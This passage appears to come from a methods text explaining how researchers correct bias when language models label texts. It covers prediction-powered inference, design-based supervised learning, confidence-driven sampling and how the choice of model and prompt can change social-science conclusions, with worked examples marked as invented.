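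Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how wide the margin can be. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, largely because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly, and that several common alternatives treat the error rates as known exactly.

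### Error rates from another period or source

The correction can make a figure less accurate if the error rates come from different texts. For the Latin American extracts from sources likely to be ironic, GPT-4o's coding gives a share of 73.6%, compared with the expert's 53.1%. Correcting GPT-4o's figure with its error rates on the original collection moves it further from the expert's, to 87%.

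Applying early error rates to later decades causes a similar distortion. Suppose irony stays at 10% and the false-positive rate falls from 0.29 to 0.25. The measured share falls to 30.5%, and correcting it with the old rate gives 2.9%. The historian would then report that irony had almost disappeared. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.15, the correction would give −15%. Edwards and colleagues explain that a share below zero or above one means that the assumed error rates could not have produced the measured share. This check would miss the 2.9% error because 2.9% is a plausible share.

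*From case counts to probability sampling* simulates the monitoring of an epidemic. It applies the correction to each week's test results and notes that the correction relies on constant error rates. Where error rates may differ between groups, Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating recall and specificity separately for each group. A historian would therefore need enough ironic test texts from every period and newspaper to estimate recall in each.

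### Prediction-powered inference

A random sample of human labels can correct a total without separate estimates of recall and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of the model's labels on the texts nobody coded by hand, then subtract the model's average error on the hand-coded sample:

estimate = average model label on uncoded texts − average of (model label − human label) on coded texts

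For stance, the researcher can score favour as 1, against as −1 and none as 0, so the average score is the net stance. Suppose a historian draws 500 of 20,000 articles at random and has people code them. The model's errors on those 500 are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Model's label | Articles | Model minus human |
|---|---|---|
| Favour, should be against | 25 | +2 |
| Against, should be favour | 5 | −2 |
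| None, should be against; or favour, should be none | 40 | +1 |
| None, should be favour; or against, should be none | 30 | −1 |
| Correct | 400 | 0 |

The differences add up to 50, so the model's labels are on average 0.10 too favourable, or 10 points of net stance. If the model's labels give a net stance of +3 points for the other 19,500 articles, the corrected figure is −7, which changes the result from slight net support to net opposition.

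The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N), where V₁ is the variance of the differences on the n coded texts and V₂ is the variance of the model's labels on the N uncoded ones. Here V₁ is 0.37 and V₂ is about 0.74, which gives a margin of ±5.5 points. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.80, which gives ±7.8 points. If their net stance is −4 points, that margin is too wide to show that opposition is ahead. To get a margin of ±5.5 points from human labels alone, the historian would have to code just over 1,000 articles.

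Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the method also reduced the number of human labels needed in other fields. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labels with the method and 449 without it. The reduction was smaller for gene activity, from 900 labels to 764.

The method can give a wider confidence interval than human labels alone. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that this happens when the variance of the model's labels is more than twice their covariance with the human labels. By this test, GPT-4o's irony labels for the Latin American newspapers were too poor to use, because their published error rates imply an interval about 50% wider than the human labels alone would give.

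*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's labels by a number, λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ to 1 leaves the method unchanged, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. For GPT-4o's irony labels, the best λ would be about 0.2, and 500 human labels would then give about as much precision as 560 used alone. In small samples, λ can be chosen badly. Song and colleagues cite a result showing that, for normally distributed data, the adjusted method helps only if the correlation between model and human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. With 102 human labels, that threshold is 0.1.

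The human-coded texts must be representative of the texts that only the model labels, and the researcher must not also use them to improve the model. Song and colleagues call this reuse double-dipping. A historian who rewrites a prompt until it does well on 500 articles, then uses the same articles to estimate the model's errors, will underestimate those errors. Using one sample to develop the prompt and another for the correction avoids this.

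Measuring a trend requires a separate random sample from each period. With 500 coded articles in each of two decades and errors like those in the table, the margin of error for the change would be about ±7.7 points, so a real shift of 6 points could easily go undetected. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning such studies.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe one case in which labels from another year can help. They used human labels from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014, because the main change between the years was how common plankton was. The equivalent assumption for a newspaper is that irony may become rarer or more common while ironic and sincere articles each keep the same style, which is hard to believe over several decades.

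### Design-based supervised learning

A researcher who oversamples hard cases, or wants to relate stance to the date and the newspaper, can use a closely related method. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, give every text an adjusted label:

adjusted label = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, Y is the human label, and π is the probability that the researcher selected the text for hand-coding. R is 1 for texts people coded and 0 for the rest, so an uncoded text keeps its prediction. A small statistical model predicts each text's human label from the language model's label and details such as which newspaper published it. For each text, it is trained only on other hand-coded texts.

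Suppose a historian hand-codes one article in 40, so π is 0.025, and the predicted probability of irony for a certain kind of article is 0.30. Uncoded articles of that kind get a value of 0.30. A coded article gets 0.30 + 40 × 0.70 = 28.3 if it is ironic and 0.30 − 40 × 0.30 = −11.7 if it is sincere.

These numbers make no sense for a single article, but they average out correctly. Among 40 ironic articles of this kind, on average one has a label of 28.3 and 39 have a label of 0.30. These add up to 40, so the average label is 1. Among 40 sincere articles, on average one has a label of −11.7 and 39 have a label of 0.30, so the average is 0. The averages would still be correct if the predictions were worse. The historian can then use the adjusted labels in an ordinary regression on year or newspaper.

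The method requires the researcher to know π, the probability of sampling a given text, for every text, and π must never be zero. The sampling plan for hard cases meets both conditions because its weights are 1/π, but a sample picked by eye does not.

Egami and colleagues show that even highly accurate labels need correction. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals from a regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated the share of each label in 17 existing datasets, using the language model Flan-UL2 and 100 human labels. On misinformation, the model was 77.6% accurate, but its estimated shares were off by 9 percentage points. The corrected estimates had almost no bias and a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, which made them about as precise as estimates from 135 human labels. On toxic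 language, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, adding its labels with the correction reduced the typical error only from 5.0 points to 4.9.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on regressions in four datasets, with labels from four models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. On average, both methods came closer to the result from a fully hand-coded dataset than human labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but on one misinformation dataset it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and human labels alone, and the researchers could not find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. Egami and colleagues used 100 labels, but they were estimating a single share, which is simpler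 than estimating several regression coefficients.

### Choosing texts by the model's confidence

Human coding is more useful on texts the model is likely to get wrong. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, asked GPT-4o to label each text and then to give the probability that the label was right. They used the first human labels to train a second program to predict the model's errors from these probabilities. Texts with a high predicted risk of error then had a greater chance of selection for human coding. The final estimate weights each human-coded text by 1/π, where π is its chance of selection, and uses a parameter λ to limit the influence of poor model labels.

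One of their tests used 2,300 headlines, labelled for whether they agreed that global warming is a serious concern. The researchers tested whether words such as "expert" and "proven" were more common in headlines that agreed. These words were less common in those headlines when people did the labelling, but more common when GPT-4o did. In 100 trials, the confidence interval from GPT-4o's labels never contained the correct value. Yet GPT-4o agreed with people better on these headlines (kappa 0.57) than on the study's other two tasks, politeness and political bias.

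The researchers' method, confidence-driven inference, gave intervals that contained the correct value in 96% of trials. With it, 500 human labels gave estimates as precise as about 1,010 human labels would have given alone. With randomly chosen texts and no λ, the 500 labels were equivalent to about 570. On political bias, the full method's gain was 30% for left-leaning articles and 64% for right-leaning ones.

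The method depends on the model tending to be less confident when it is wrong. GPT-4o's stated probabilities rose with its accuracy here, but the internal probabilities that the UK Department for Transport examined were near 100% for every label. If the stated probabilities are uninformative, the estimate stays unbiased but may be less precise. Gligorić and colleagues warn against applying the method where texts change over time.

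### How often the choice of model changes a conclusion

Without a correction, a finding can depend on which model and prompt the researcher used. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from such choices, whether deliberate or accidental. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. The tasks included identifying stance towards global warming and the political positions of party manifestos.

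The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and with each set of model labels, and checked whether the conclusion was the same. The table shows the results for the best and worst models.

| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
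| Finds a difference that the human labels don't show | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Misses a difference that they do show | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Finds the opposite difference | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Overall risk | 31.2% | 50.3% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. Even when GPT-4o found the right difference, its estimate of the difference's size was off by 41% on average.

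A researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of hypotheses and reversed it for 68.3%. These figures include very small models that a careful researcher would not use. With only the seven best models, someone could still invent a difference in 69.7% of cases and hide one in 68.1%.

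The error rates probably overstate how often the models' labels led to false conclusions. A difference that just misses statistical significance in the human labels is treated as no difference, so a model is counted as wrong if its labels make that difference just significant. Near the significance threshold, the rate of false findings approached 70%. But many errors occurred far from it, and the researchers report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. They had also removed texts on which human coders disagreed, so the models coded fewer ambiguous texts than they would in an archive.

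Larger models reduced the risk, but with diminishing returns. It was 50% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 37% for the one with 8 billion and 32% for the one with 70 billion. Higher accuracy also reduced the risk, though one task still had a risk of 16% with a weighted F1 of 0.96. Prompt style explained very little of the variation in risk, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee correct conclusions. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and no comparable test seems to exist for models from late 2026.

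Human labels made the biggest difference. With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model, the rate of false findings was about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for model labels with no statistical correction. Confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to about 5%, which is what the test is designed to allow, but like the other corrections it missed many real differences. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model.

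Different measures may explain why this last result seems to conflict with the studies in which corrected labels beat human labels alone. Egami, Audinet de Pieuchon and their colleagues measured how far estimates were from the correct value, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about significance. A correction could improve the typical estimate and still miss more differences if it sometimes produces very wide intervals. A study should therefore report the result from its human labels alone next to the corrected one.

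Baumann and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and hypotheses in advance, and report the results from every combination they tried. In a stance study, researchers could report the range of net stance figures from three models and five prompts, and they should say so if the sign changes within that range.

### What no correction can repair

All these methods move the model's total towards the one human coders would have produced, so they can't help if the coders were answering the wrong question. In the invented comments on licensing AI developers, net stance was −33 points towards "AI" and zero towards the licence. If people and model both code stance towards "AI" perfectly, the correction is zero and the ministry still doesn't know what commenters think of the licence.

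Disagreement between human coders causes a similar problem. When four people looked for straw men in research papers, their labels differed so much that using one coder's would move the corrected total towards 5% and using another's would move it towards 28%. Neither margin of error would account for the disagreement. The researcher can repeat the correction with each coder's labels and report the range, but whose reading of irony is right can't be settled statistically.

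If the coders saw the model's suggestions first, the correction will be too small, and the confidence interval will be narrower even though the figure may still be wrong.

Missing labels can bias every method, even using human labels alone, when the chance that a label is missing depends on the label itself. Song and colleagues demonstrate this with data on house prices. It could happen in an archive if coders skip passages they can't interpret and those passages are more often ironic than the rest. Texts left out of the corpus, such as public comments below a minimum length, can cause the same bias.

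The corrections adjust totals and averages but don't change the labels on individual texts. A ministry could use them to estimate that about 40% of respondents oppose its plan, but to find out whether a particular respondent does, it would still have to read that person's submission.
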